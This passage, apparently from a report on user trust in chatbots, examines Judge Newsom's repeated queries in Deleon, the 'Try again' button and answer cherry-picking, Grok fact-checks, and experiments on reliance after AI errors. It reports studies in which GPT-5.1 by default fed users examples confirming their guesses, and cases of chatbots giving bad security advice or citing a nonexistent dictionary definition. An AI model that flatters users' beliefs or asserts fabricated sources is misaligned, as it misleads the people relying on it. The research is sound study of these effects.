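The experiments covered so far recorded ratings, choices and short comments, so they show little of how a person reasons from a changed answer to a judgement about the model. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, set out that reasoning in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's decision. He published it in September 2024 alongside Rosenbaum's opinion in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), with an appendix containing thirty chatbot answers in full.

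### The second answer

Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store by pointing a handgun at the cashier. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. All three judges thought the court's earlier decisions were wrong to count pointing a gun as physical restraint, but they had to follow those decisions, so nothing a chatbot wrote could have changed Deleon's sentence.

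Newsom wanted to know the phrase's ordinary meaning. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which described limiting someone's movement by physical force or with a device such as handcuffs. Newsom had expected roughly that. He didn't want to accept an answer just because it matched his own view, so he put the same question to Claude, which gave much the same definition.

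He then asked Claude again, though he doesn't recall why, beyond a "better safe than sorry" instinct. The second answer was shorter. It gave only handcuffs as an example of a device, while the first had also listed straps and restraining jackets, and it left out a passage about police and medical uses. This "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", Newsom writes. He worried that Claude was misreporting its prediction of how people use the phrase, or had no accurate prediction to report. He points out that the definitions in a printed dictionary don't change within a few seconds.

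The two answers differed without contradicting each other, and that was enough to alarm him. His alarm made sense only if a chatbot should give the same answer every time, like a dictionary. He shared that expectation with the many Americans who think ChatGPT looks up its answers.

Asking twice in one chat probably shortened the second answer, so chance may not have been the main cause. Newsom mentions in a footnote that he repeated the question in the same chat, where Claude's input included its first answer. When he later asked Claude ten times in new chats, all ten answers were longer than the one that had unsettled him, and all ten mentioned law enforcement, which that one did not.

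### From alarm to reassurance

Newsom next put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat every time. He used the free versions of August 2024, which are now long out of date. His reasoning about the thirty answers went as follows:

1. Wildly different answers would suggest that a model had no settled view of the phrase, while answers with a common core would justify more confidence.
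2. The answers differed in length, structure and examples, but they all tied restraint to physical force or a physical object.
3. The differences had a technical explanation, because chatbots normally run with settings that introduce some variation on purpose.
4. People stopped in the street and asked for the meaning of the phrase would also word their answers differently, and whatever those answers had in common would be the ordinary meaning.
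5. The models' answers varied in much the same way, so the variation made them look more useful as a guide to ordinary meaning.

The first three steps are sound. Thirty is also a reasonable number of answers, because if each had a 10% chance of departing from the common core, all thirty would share it only 4% of the time. One of Newsom's law clerks also asked an OpenAI model the question at a temperature of zero and got a similar definition.

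But some of the differences in detail could matter in court. Four of Claude's ten answers gave blocking a person's path as an example of physical restraint. In one robbery case that Rosenbaum cites, the defendants had pointed guns at people and blocked one victim's path, and another appeals court upheld the longer sentence. All twenty answers from Claude and Gemini mentioned confining someone to a room or other space, but only one of ChatGPT's ten clearly did. These differences aren't contradictions, because the answers gave examples, not complete lists. But whether the thirty answers share a core depends on how closely someone compares them, and the person who compared them here already knew what he expected to find.

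His question also made a contradiction unlikely, because he asked for a definition, not whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier. None of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat. Two chats that gave nearly identical definitions could still have given different answers about the robbery, and Newsom would not have found out.

### Whether his confidence would survive a contradiction

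A few months earlier, in an insurance case called *Snell*, Newsom had asked ChatGPT the kind of question that can produce contradictory answers. The insurance covered landscaping, and he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be considered part of landscaping. Newsom reported one answer, and researchers have since repeated the question.

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT the question 100 times. It gave a plain yes 68 times. In 18 answers it said the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and in 14 it said yes only under certain conditions. None of the answers was a flat no, but two picked at random would fall into different groups about 49% of the time.

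In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein did get a contradiction when they asked GPT-3.5 the two questions Newsom had asked in *Snell*, first what "landscaping" means and then whether installing a trampoline counts. The model answered that installing one is "not typically considered landscaping". They traced the reversal to small differences in how the model had worded its definition. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to accept the trampoline as to reject it. If the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning", the model tended to reject the trampoline.

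This makes Newsom's distinction between form and substance less reliable than it looks, because a harmless difference in one answer can change the next answer. He avoided the problem in *Deleon* by asking only one question per chat, but most users ask follow-up questions and can't avoid it that way.

By Newsom's own test, conflicting answers should reduce confidence in the model. But his comparison with people in the street could excuse them, because people also disagree about what words mean. The 68 plain answers and 32 qualified ones might only show that most speakers would call the work landscaping and some would hesitate. No set of answers would count against the model for a person who accepted both arguments, because they could take agreement as proof that the model is reliable and disagreement as proof that the language is unsettled.

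Newsom applies the comparison only to answers that differ "around the margins", and he writes that he would have lost confidence in the models if their answers had been wildly different. So his inference wouldn't hold for a real contradiction. He doesn't say how many conflicting answers out of thirty would be too many.

### Thirty answers are not thirty speakers

The comparison with a street survey has drawn the most direct criticism. Lee and Egbert, whom Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, argue that variation between a model's answers resembles "a single person who is repeatedly asked the same question". A person asked to define a phrase ten times would also vary the wording, and nobody would count the answers as ten people's views. By this argument, Newsom's thirty answers count as at most three respondents.

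His own appendix supports this. All ten of Gemini's answers open with the same 19-word sentence, and all ten of Claude's end with an offer to elaborate, similarities that would be unlikely if each set had come from ten different people.

The comparison has some basis. A language model learns the statistical patterns of an enormous amount of text, and if it learns them well, the text it generates should show the same patterns, so many samples might reflect the range of ways people write. But Waldon and colleagues point out that companies train chatbots further on instructions paired with example answers, and on ratings of which answers are better. Much of that material is nothing like everyday speech, and some of it comes from other models.

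A simpler objection to Newsom's fifth step is that a bad guide to ordinary meaning is about as likely to give varying answers as a good one, so variation can't help anyone tell them apart. A model trained on quite unrepresentative text would also vary, and raising the temperature makes answers vary more without adding any information about how people talk. Newsom was right to stop worrying about the differences, but he had no reason to find them encouraging.

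### Opinions about language

A related complaint is that a chatbot's definition is an opinion, not data. Researchers who study how people use a phrase collect examples of its use. A chatbot asked what the phrase means gives a statement about it instead, and asking again produces more statements.

Those statements may not match the patterns the model has learned. Waldon and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that language models generally give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. But when asked directly whether a sentence was good English, a model could give an answer that conflicted with those probabilities.

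One reply is that a dictionary definition is also an opinion, written by a few editors, and the critics accept that judges can shop around for the dictionary that suits them. Newsom proposes chatbots only as an addition to dictionaries and other traditional tools, and he disclaims any "scientific certainty". That seems a fair defence of consulting a chatbot as one more opinion, but it doesn't show that repeated answers work like a survey.

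A survey may be more practical than Newsom suggests, because it would need only a sample of speakers. He imagines questioning every living speaker of American English, which he calls "totally unrealistic". Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a Supreme Court argument that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions, and some justices have since looked at survey evidence. Comparing a model's answers with survey responses about the same phrase would also test Newsom's assumption that the two vary in similar ways.

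### What agreement can hide

Thirty matching answers to one wording can't show what a different wording would have produced. Waldon and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on Ministral, a small model with downloadable weights. The model answered Newsom's exact question by defining "physically restrained" in terms of physical force or means, much as the larger chatbots had. When they asked instead what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase in ordinary English, it listed six, including feeling held back emotionally or psychologically.

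The team calls this a clear contradiction, which seems too strong. The new question invited several meanings, and the answer still began with physical means. The trampoline question gave a clearer reversal. Ministral's first answer was that the work is a form of landscaping, but when the team added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer became that the work typically isn't landscaping. Waldon and colleagues consider the addition neutral, though it could easily be read as a hint. They took only one answer to each wording and offer the results as a demonstration, so we can't tell how often such reversals happen.

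Agreement between different companies' models is not much safer to rely on. Grimmelmann and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice question about a prenuptial agreement dispute in which a wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. The question was which filing date determined the length of the marriage. Nearly every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, even when the team swapped the two dates. A judge who asked both models might well have taken their agreement as confirmation, when they were only responding to the order of the options.

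Newsom's thirty answers may also have missed an ambiguity that Waldon and colleagues see in the phrase "physically restrained" when it is read on its own. A "verbally restrained" senator might be one whom a colleague has held back with words, or one who chooses words carefully. Likewise, "physically restrained" can describe how somebody was held back or how little they moved. The second sense is surely rarer, and a street survey might miss it too. Waldon and colleagues conclude that in the sentencing guidelines the phrase refers to restraint by physical means. They therefore read the guideline much as Newsom does, but don't think asking a chatbot is a reliable way to find out what it means.

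They would rather have judges ask a chatbot for the strongest argument on each side. Variation is then useful, because a different answer may contain an argument the judge hadn't considered. Each argument still needs checking, since Ministral supported one of its arguments with a Merriam-Webster definition that doesn't exist.

Nobody in this debate objects to repeating the question. Grimmelmann and colleagues call it "surely correct" that such experiments need several runs, and Waldon and colleagues credit Newsom with using several models and disclosing his prompts. The disagreement is over what the repeats measure. They are useful for showing how stable a model's answer is under one wording, but they don't show whether the answer is true of English speakers.

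### One careful user

Newsom's concurrence is valuable because it records, stage by stage, how someone with no technical training changed his mind. Learning that chatbots sample their answers calmed him. In the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, participants who watched a video explaining the same thing became less willing to accept contradictory answers. Both reactions are reasonable, because Newsom had seen a change of wording, while the participants had seen contradictions.

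He is a poor stand-in for ordinary users, however. He interprets words for a living, had law clerks to help him and read technical papers to find out why the answers differed. Most people never get a second answer. He had also defended the use of chatbots in *Snell*, which gave him a reason to look for an explanation that would still justify using them. A judge who gave up on chatbots after the second answer would probably not have published an opinion about it.

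The case also shows much more about the judge's trust than about his reliance. He had read the phrase the same way before he asked, and precedent had already decided Deleon's appeal. We don't know what he would have done if all thirty answers had agreed on a different reading from his.

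## Trying again until the answer suits

Newsom published all thirty answers he got, so readers could check his interpretation. Most people who repeat a question don't keep a record of the answers. ChatGPT has a button under each answer, once called "Regenerate" and now "Try again", that generates a new answer to the same question. Users can keep pressing it until they get an answer they like, then treat that one as the model's answer.

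### Why people press the button

Retrying is harmless when the result is a matter of taste. Someone who needs a toast for a sister's wedding can generate eight and use the funniest. The toasts don't contradict each other, and the user can judge each one by reading it, so throwing seven away loses no evidence. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket describes using the button in roughly this way, to make several versions and choose the best.

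Checking a fact is different, because the rejected answers are also evidence. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a yes and then a no, the contradiction is a sign that the model is unreliable on this question.

Suppose another user asks the same thing while hoping for a yes. They get a no, press the button, get a yes and stop. On screen, this looks just like checking, but someone who was checking might also have pressed the button if the first answer had been yes, and the hopeful user would not have. The participants in the Nobel experiment who chose the passage that matched their beliefs were cherry-picking too, but they had the conflicting passages in front of them and couldn't ask for more.

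Retrying only after a surprising answer can be reasonable. If a chatbot contradicts something the user has good reason to believe, a mistake is more likely than usual, so a second look makes sense. But the user is wrong to disregard the first answer once they have the second.

### What the last answer is worth

If a model gives the wanted answer 20% of the time, a user has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting it at least once in five independent tries, even though the model gives the opposite answer four times as often.

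Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of yes/no question, and the correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A user who wants a yes stops asking as soon as the model says yes, then tells a friend only about that answer. The friend's conclusion should depend on how many times the user was willing to ask.

| Maximum tries | Chance of getting a yes if "yes" is true | Chance of getting a yes if "yes" is false | Chance that "yes" is true, once the user reports a yes |
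|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 53% |

A yes from the model is decent evidence if the user asked only once. If the user asked ten times, a friend who hears about the yes learns almost nothing, because the user would probably have gotten one even if the correct answer were no.

The user knows more than the friend, having seen the rejected answers. If three noes came before the yes, the chance that "yes" is true is only about 6%, and the decision to stop there doesn't change that figure. So stopping at a welcome answer misleads people only if they never saw the earlier answers, have forgotten them or dismiss them as glitches. (For a real model, which may repeat the same mistake, 6% is too low.)

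Trying again can only produce answers that the model sometimes gives. GPT-4o answered "no" to the switch dilemma about 31% of the time, so a user hoping for a "no" would have had a 67% chance of getting one within three tries. It never answered "yes" to pushing the stranger off the bridge, so trying again would not have helped a user hoping for that answer.

### When the earlier answer disappears

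ChatGPT apparently makes rejected answers easy to forget. Forum user ZhurinovBeket complained that the counter for regenerated answers had disappeared and that each new answer now replaced the previous one. According to a reply in the thread, "Try again" does work this way, and no setting restores the old behaviour. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and such details change often.

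If the reply is right, the button removes the conflict that made readers of the Nobel passages more cautious. Someone who returns to the chat a week later, or a friend who gets a screenshot of it, will see one question and one confident answer.

The reply suggests typing "regenerate" as a new message instead, which leaves both answers visible. A new chat is even better, because the first answer stays in the old chat and can't influence the second.

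### What conversation records miss

Records of real conversations can easily miss people who retry until they are satisfied. Biswas and Lin classified only the messages that users wrote after an answer, so they would not have counted presses of a retry button. If someone rejected two answers and carried on from the third, the record might well contain only the third, and the study would then count that person as having accepted it.

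The records do show people objecting in writing. Users who had just disputed an answer were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute the next one than users who had just accepted an answer. A gap of 18.3 points remained when the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, so most of the difference arises because users dispute answers more often in some conversations than in others.

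In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70.6% of the answers that made a checkable claim. They may have been pressing for an answer they wanted or been right to object, and the study's labels can't distinguish the two. These conversations were more common in technical help than in writing (14.0% against 5.2%), so code that didn't work may explain more of them than unwelcome opinions.

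### Asking Grok in public

Repeated questions are easier to see on X, where users can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public reply. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the best-documented case. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok, but when he tagged Grok himself, its reply contradicted him.

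Users then tagged Grok 353 times under the video and received 312 replies, which sometimes switched between confirming and denying the damage within a minute. Before a Community Note (a correction that X's users write and rate) appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If the replies had been independent, a user who wanted that answer would have had an 84% chance of getting it within five tries.

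DFRLab counted requests from users in general, though, so the case doesn't show that anyone kept asking until Grok gave the answer they wanted. People on X don't need to, because they can scroll through Grok's replies to other users and pick one they like. Retrying wouldn't have helped with every rumour, either. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel.

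Many people who tag Grok probably have a preferred answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, found users asking it to settle polarised political arguments. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, describe people using it as an advocate to support their side of a dispute, or arguing with it directly. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a language model to classify 47,899 requests such as "is this true", and the model labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users were tagging Grok to mock whoever had written the post.

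Evidence that people want a particular answer doesn't show that they retry until they get it. Even someone who repeats a request may just be trying to get a first answer, since Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of requests.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 76.8% of users in its data tagged Grok only once, but this is weak evidence that retrying is rare. The data are a random sample of Grok's replies, so a person who tagged it five times in an afternoon could easily appear only once. The figure also covers questions on any subject, not only repeats of the same question.

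Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem* gives anecdotes about Donald Trump supporters who were annoyed that Grok wouldn't confirm their views on tariffs and other subjects, and about users who argued back and forth with it. Arguing is different from asking the same question again, because each message adds a new objection.

TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* describes a clearer case of repeating a question. On a Sunday, Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and TheWrap got the same result when it tried. The next day, the same query produced six paragraphs about how complex the question was. TheWrap was checking the answer rather than looking for one it preferred, and an overnight change to Grok could explain the difference as well as chance could.

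### When every example fits

No published experiment seems to isolate motivated resampling, in which people ask again because they dislike the answer. Such an experiment would give people a stake in the answer, randomly assign them a welcome or unwelcome first answer, and count how often each group asked for another. The welcome and unwelcome answers would also have to be equally believable, since people have good reason to recheck an answer that looks wrong. Existing studies each test part of this design.

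People can cherry-pick without trying again, by stopping at a first answer that suits them. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025), participants used either GPT-3.5 or Google to find out how many LGBTQIA+ people had held elected office in India or Ireland. The researchers then interviewed them about whether they had checked what they were told. They conclude that ChatGPT can give users false answers that fit their beliefs and that they don't check. But the study didn't compare welcome answers with unwelcome ones, so participants might have trusted an answer they disliked just as much.

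In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how a run of agreeable evidence affects belief. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated their best guess and how sure they were, and between rounds the chatbot gave them another example.

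A person who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns nothing about whether the guess is right, because the example fits both the guess and the true rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would rule the guess out. Some participants got examples that the researchers had chosen without regard to anyone's guess, while others got examples that GPT-5.1 produced without special instructions on how to choose them.

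| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| GPT-5.1, told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| GPT-5.1, told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as much damage as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap in confidence.

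Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Such a person multiplies the probability of each possible rule by how likely the new example is under that rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This works if the examples come from the true rule. If the chatbot draws them from the person's own guess, each new example tends to favour that guess again. On average, the share of people who hold each guess stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth while its members grow more certain.

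Someone who keeps only the answers they like builds up the same kind of biased sample, but selects it themselves. Unlike participants in the number game, who could not know which examples the chatbot had left out, a person pressing "Try again" has seen the rejected answers and could allow for them. Nobody has tested whether people do.

### Retrying without a favourite

One experiment in *Confirmation bias* shows what people can achieve by regenerating answers when they have little reason to prefer one over another. It gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with two possible answers to each question. They could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, regenerate its answers and clear the conversation, and the instructions recommended cross-examining it. Each person's set included one question that the model had got wrong when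 the researchers asked it directly.

Participants answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly. In 40 of the 72 conversations, they got contradictory statements from the model, combined what they learned from different questions, or both. The contradictions generally left them with little confidence in the model's answer, which is a case of local detection. In another 20 conversations, the model supported the right answer this time and didn't obviously contradict itself later, either by chance or because of how the participant phrased the question.

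But participants were right only 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. They must have ended up wrong in roughly 100 conversations where the model's original answer had been right. More questioning gave people more chances both to find a mistake and to be talked out of a correct answer. The analysis doesn't separate regenerated answers from other follow-ups, so we can't tell how much the regenerate button contributed to either outcome.

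### Whether people want agreement

Cherry-picking would be less of a danger if people liked advice that goes against them, and Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found some sign that they do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, they used a questionnaire to measure what 121 people valued, then showed each person three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, two advisers recommended the party, one because going shows care and the other because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

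Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. The third adviser should have come last if people only wanted to hear that they were right.

However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so the third adviser may sometimes have recommended what a participant already wanted to do. It was also the only one of the three to argue for the other option, which would make it attractive to anyone who wanted to read both sides. Participants were also only choosing whom to ask, and a person can enjoy a good argument without acting on it. Similarly, one reader of GPT-4's ten answers liked having several because there was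 always something to approve of.

The preference for the dissenting adviser weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. The dissenting adviser lost 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that agreed with them on everything, and was no longer ahead. When the task was to act on their behalf, participants rejected all three advisers 38% of the time.

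## Whether distrust spreads to other questions

Someone who keeps pressing "Try again" has not given up on the chatbot, and experiments with chatbots suggest that people often keep relying on an assistant after several errors. A common claim about automated systems is that one visible failure makes people abandon the system. If this applied to contradictions, a user who got two conflicting answers about a medicine would also stop relying on the chatbot for tax questions and travel plans. However, the research behind the claim is older and mostly tested something else.

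### Where the claim comes from

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people use machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They cite earlier work on close relationships, which found that trust depends at first on how well one person can predict what the other will do. They list predictability, reliability and ability among the things that lead people to trust automation. A chatbot that reverses its answer is unpredictable, and new users should react most strongly because they have little else to judge it by.

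But in Lee and See's review, a failure can reduce trust in one part of a system without ruining trust in the rest. They use the term "functional specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows the abilities of a system's separate parts. A pilot with high functional specificity might distrust one autopilot mode and still use the others. Users who distrust an AI model only on the question where it contradicted itself resemble this pilot, while general distrust of the model is closer to low functional specificity.

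The best-known evidence for abandonment comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of its five experiments, the task was to forecast from application files how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the first experiment, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

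People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, with 1,446 people in total, in which participants ranked US states by airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's.

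These participants had seen far more than one failure. The model's forecasts of student performance missed by about 23 percentile points on average and came within five points less than a fifth of the time, so a typical participant who watched 15 forecasts saw about 12 clear misses. The bet was also on the same task, so it can't show whether people would have avoided the model for a different one.

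In the first experiment, participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, whereas a chatbot user can reject one answer and accept the next. The same team later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This can be reconciled with the 2015 results, in which participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones. People may start with considerable trust in a machine and lose some of it when they see errors.

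### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November 2026, is a closer test because its four experiments measured reliance on a new question after errors on other questions. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and in the first two experiments they got about half right.

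Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the researchers chose a fifth question that each student had been unsure about. In the third, they randomly assigned 420 students to learn the answers or not, and chose a fifth question that each student had answered correctly and confidently. The table shows the share who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

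| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, not told | 38% | 48% |

Distrust spread to a new question when people learned the correct answers, but those who were unsure were far from abandoning the assistant. After four confirmed errors in a row, 61% of them still switched, though the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were close to guessing. People who didn't learn the answers relied on the always-wrong assistant about as much as on the always-right one. The gap in the last row is small enough to be chance.

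Some participants in the third experiment saw a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. They switched less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

In the fourth experiment, which compared GPT-5 with human advisers, people who disagreed with their adviser on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time if the adviser was GPT-5 and 50% of the time if it was human. Everyone learned the correct answers. By the fifth question, 90% switched if GPT-5 had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time.

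Without feedback, repeated errors did not lower participants' reliance on the assistant. In the second experiment, how often they switched to its answer showed no consistent trend over the five questions, although they resisted many of the wrong answers. When they disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions, which they had felt surer about, they switched 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. They also rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often, 4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

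None of this carried over to the fifth question, so people seem to have noticed problems with particular answers without coming to distrust the assistant in general. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

The sessions were short, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. The researchers also told the assistants to be persuasive. A chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake might defend it less skilfully, and users might then notice a pattern of errors more easily.

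### What a contradiction leaves out

Unlike feedback, a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The user might assume that the second answer corrected the first and that the problem is fixed.

Even a user who blames the model has seen it give one right answer and one wrong one, so its record is closer to that of the half-right assistant than the always-wrong one. In the first experiment, the switching rate was 80% when the assistant had confirmed errors on half the questions, compared with 95% when its record was perfect. The drop was larger in the fourth experiment, where participants had felt surer of their own answers.

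A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, whereas participants without feedback could only suspect an error from what they already knew. Its effect on trust in the model's answers to other questions may therefore lie between the results with feedback and those without. The experiments can't show where, because participants who learned that an answer was wrong always learned the right answer too.

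In 4% of the AI conversations, the assistant gave up the answer it was supposed to defend. The team doesn't report whether people relied on the assistant less on the next question, but other researchers might be able to find out from the data the team has released. They would need to be careful, because these reversals happened more often when participants had disagreed with the assistant, and nearly half involved a single question about sourdough starter.

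### Distrusting a chatbot and using it anyway

Lee and See point out that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. An operator may trust an automated system but lack the time to switch it on. Similarly, a person may distrust a chatbot but have no better source. So the lower capacity ratings in the Nobel experiment don't show that people would stop using the system, and neither do the effects on trust that students reported when a chatbot changed its style.

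In the first of the November 2026 experiments, participants switched to the always-wrong assistant's answer 61% of the time, but they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

*PaperTrail* shows a similar gap, as its claim-checking interface lowered trust without significantly changing reliance. NASA researchers each edited one AI-written draft with that interface and another with an ordinary one. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the claim-checking interface and 4.22 with the ordinary one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

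The team measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept, where 1 meant they changed nothing of substance. The averages were 0.75 with the claim-checking interface and 0.73 with the ordinary one. One participant admitted depending on the AI more because time was short. The measure is imperfect because someone who checked every claim and found nothing to correct would count as fully reliant.

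*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity experiment in which fifteen people used a chatbot to help them set up a work computer. The chatbot was trained to give good advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, such as telling participants to choose a password of three or four characters. Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 cases.

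One participant wrote that they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, but had opened the two risky firewall ports it recommended. The participants had no internet access, which probably made them more likely to follow the chatbot's advice than people at home would be. Some said they didn't know what else to do.

The clearest case of general distrust comes from this experiment's three-person pilot. One participant said that once their trust was "shattered" they immediately stopped trusting the chatbot at all. This happened only after two failures, poor directions for finding a setting and then bad advice about passwords. Another participant identified the password advice as wrong but considered the chatbot trustworthy on the two earlier tasks. The third trusted it overall despite receiving bad advice on two tasks.

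Two people's trust also recovered between tasks in the main experiment. They distrusted the chatbot's advice about locking the screen, then rated it higher on the password task, where its advice was also bad. One of them made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. Lit and colleagues observed that people often judged the chatbot by whether its directions matched what they saw on the screen. People could easily check those directions, but doing so didn't show them whether the security advice was sound.

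Convenience can also outweigh distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI instead, although they expected it to make mistakes. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

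Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the students were describing their own habits. They mainly described how often they consulted AI, rather than whether they accepted what it told them. One said they used it too much but could check its answers privately. Heavy use with careful checking isn't overreliance, so a study needs to measure both use and checking.

### An experiment that could settle it

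No published study seems to have shown people a contradiction on one question and then measured their reliance on unrelated questions days later. A suitable experiment would show everyone the same question with two answers from separate chats. One group would see matching answers, another contradictory answers, and a third contradictory answers before learning which was right. Both answers would have to be right in half the matching pairs and wrong in the other half, so that all groups saw the same share of correct answers.

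A week later, participants would answer ten new questions, first alone and then with the chatbot available. Some questions would be on the same subject as the original question and others on unrelated subjects, to show how far any distrust had spread. Participants would earn a bonus for accuracy and could look things up themselves, so relying on the chatbot would be a real choice. Researchers would record whether people opened the chatbot and how often they adopted its right and wrong answers.

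Some participants would do this second part on the first day instead, to show how quickly the effect fades. Questions about trust would come last, since asking earlier might remind people of the contradiction. The researchers would also need to compare how many people in each group returned, because those most put off by the chatbot might drop out.

A study could easily detect users abandoning the chatbot completely. If a contradiction cut the share of people who adopted the chatbot's answer from 80% to 40%, fewer than 50 people per group would be enough to detect the drop. A reasonable reaction would be much harder to detect. In the earlier worked example, a well-informed user who didn't know how good the chatbot was lost only four percentage points of confidence in its other answers.

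Detecting a fall from 80% to 76% would take about 1,700 people per group if each person disagreed with the chatbot once. If each disagreed five times, about 600 per group would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's decisions.

Providers could study this more cheaply with records they may already have. Whether a repeated question produces a contradiction is partly luck. If a model answers yes 70% of the time and no 30%, 42% of pairs of answers will contradict each other. A provider could find people who asked the same question in two separate chats, then compare how often they came back over the next month after contradictory answers and after matching ones. This would measure continued use, not whether people acted on the answers, and it would cover only the minority who ask twice.

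## Temperature, caching and how many answers to show

How many contradictions users see depends largely on settings the provider chooses. Lowering the temperature makes contradictions rarer, and caching answers hides them. Showing several answers at once reveals contradictions to people who would not have asked twice. None of these choices changes what the model has learned, so its errors can remain even when users no longer see contradictions.

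### A 70–30 question at different temperatures

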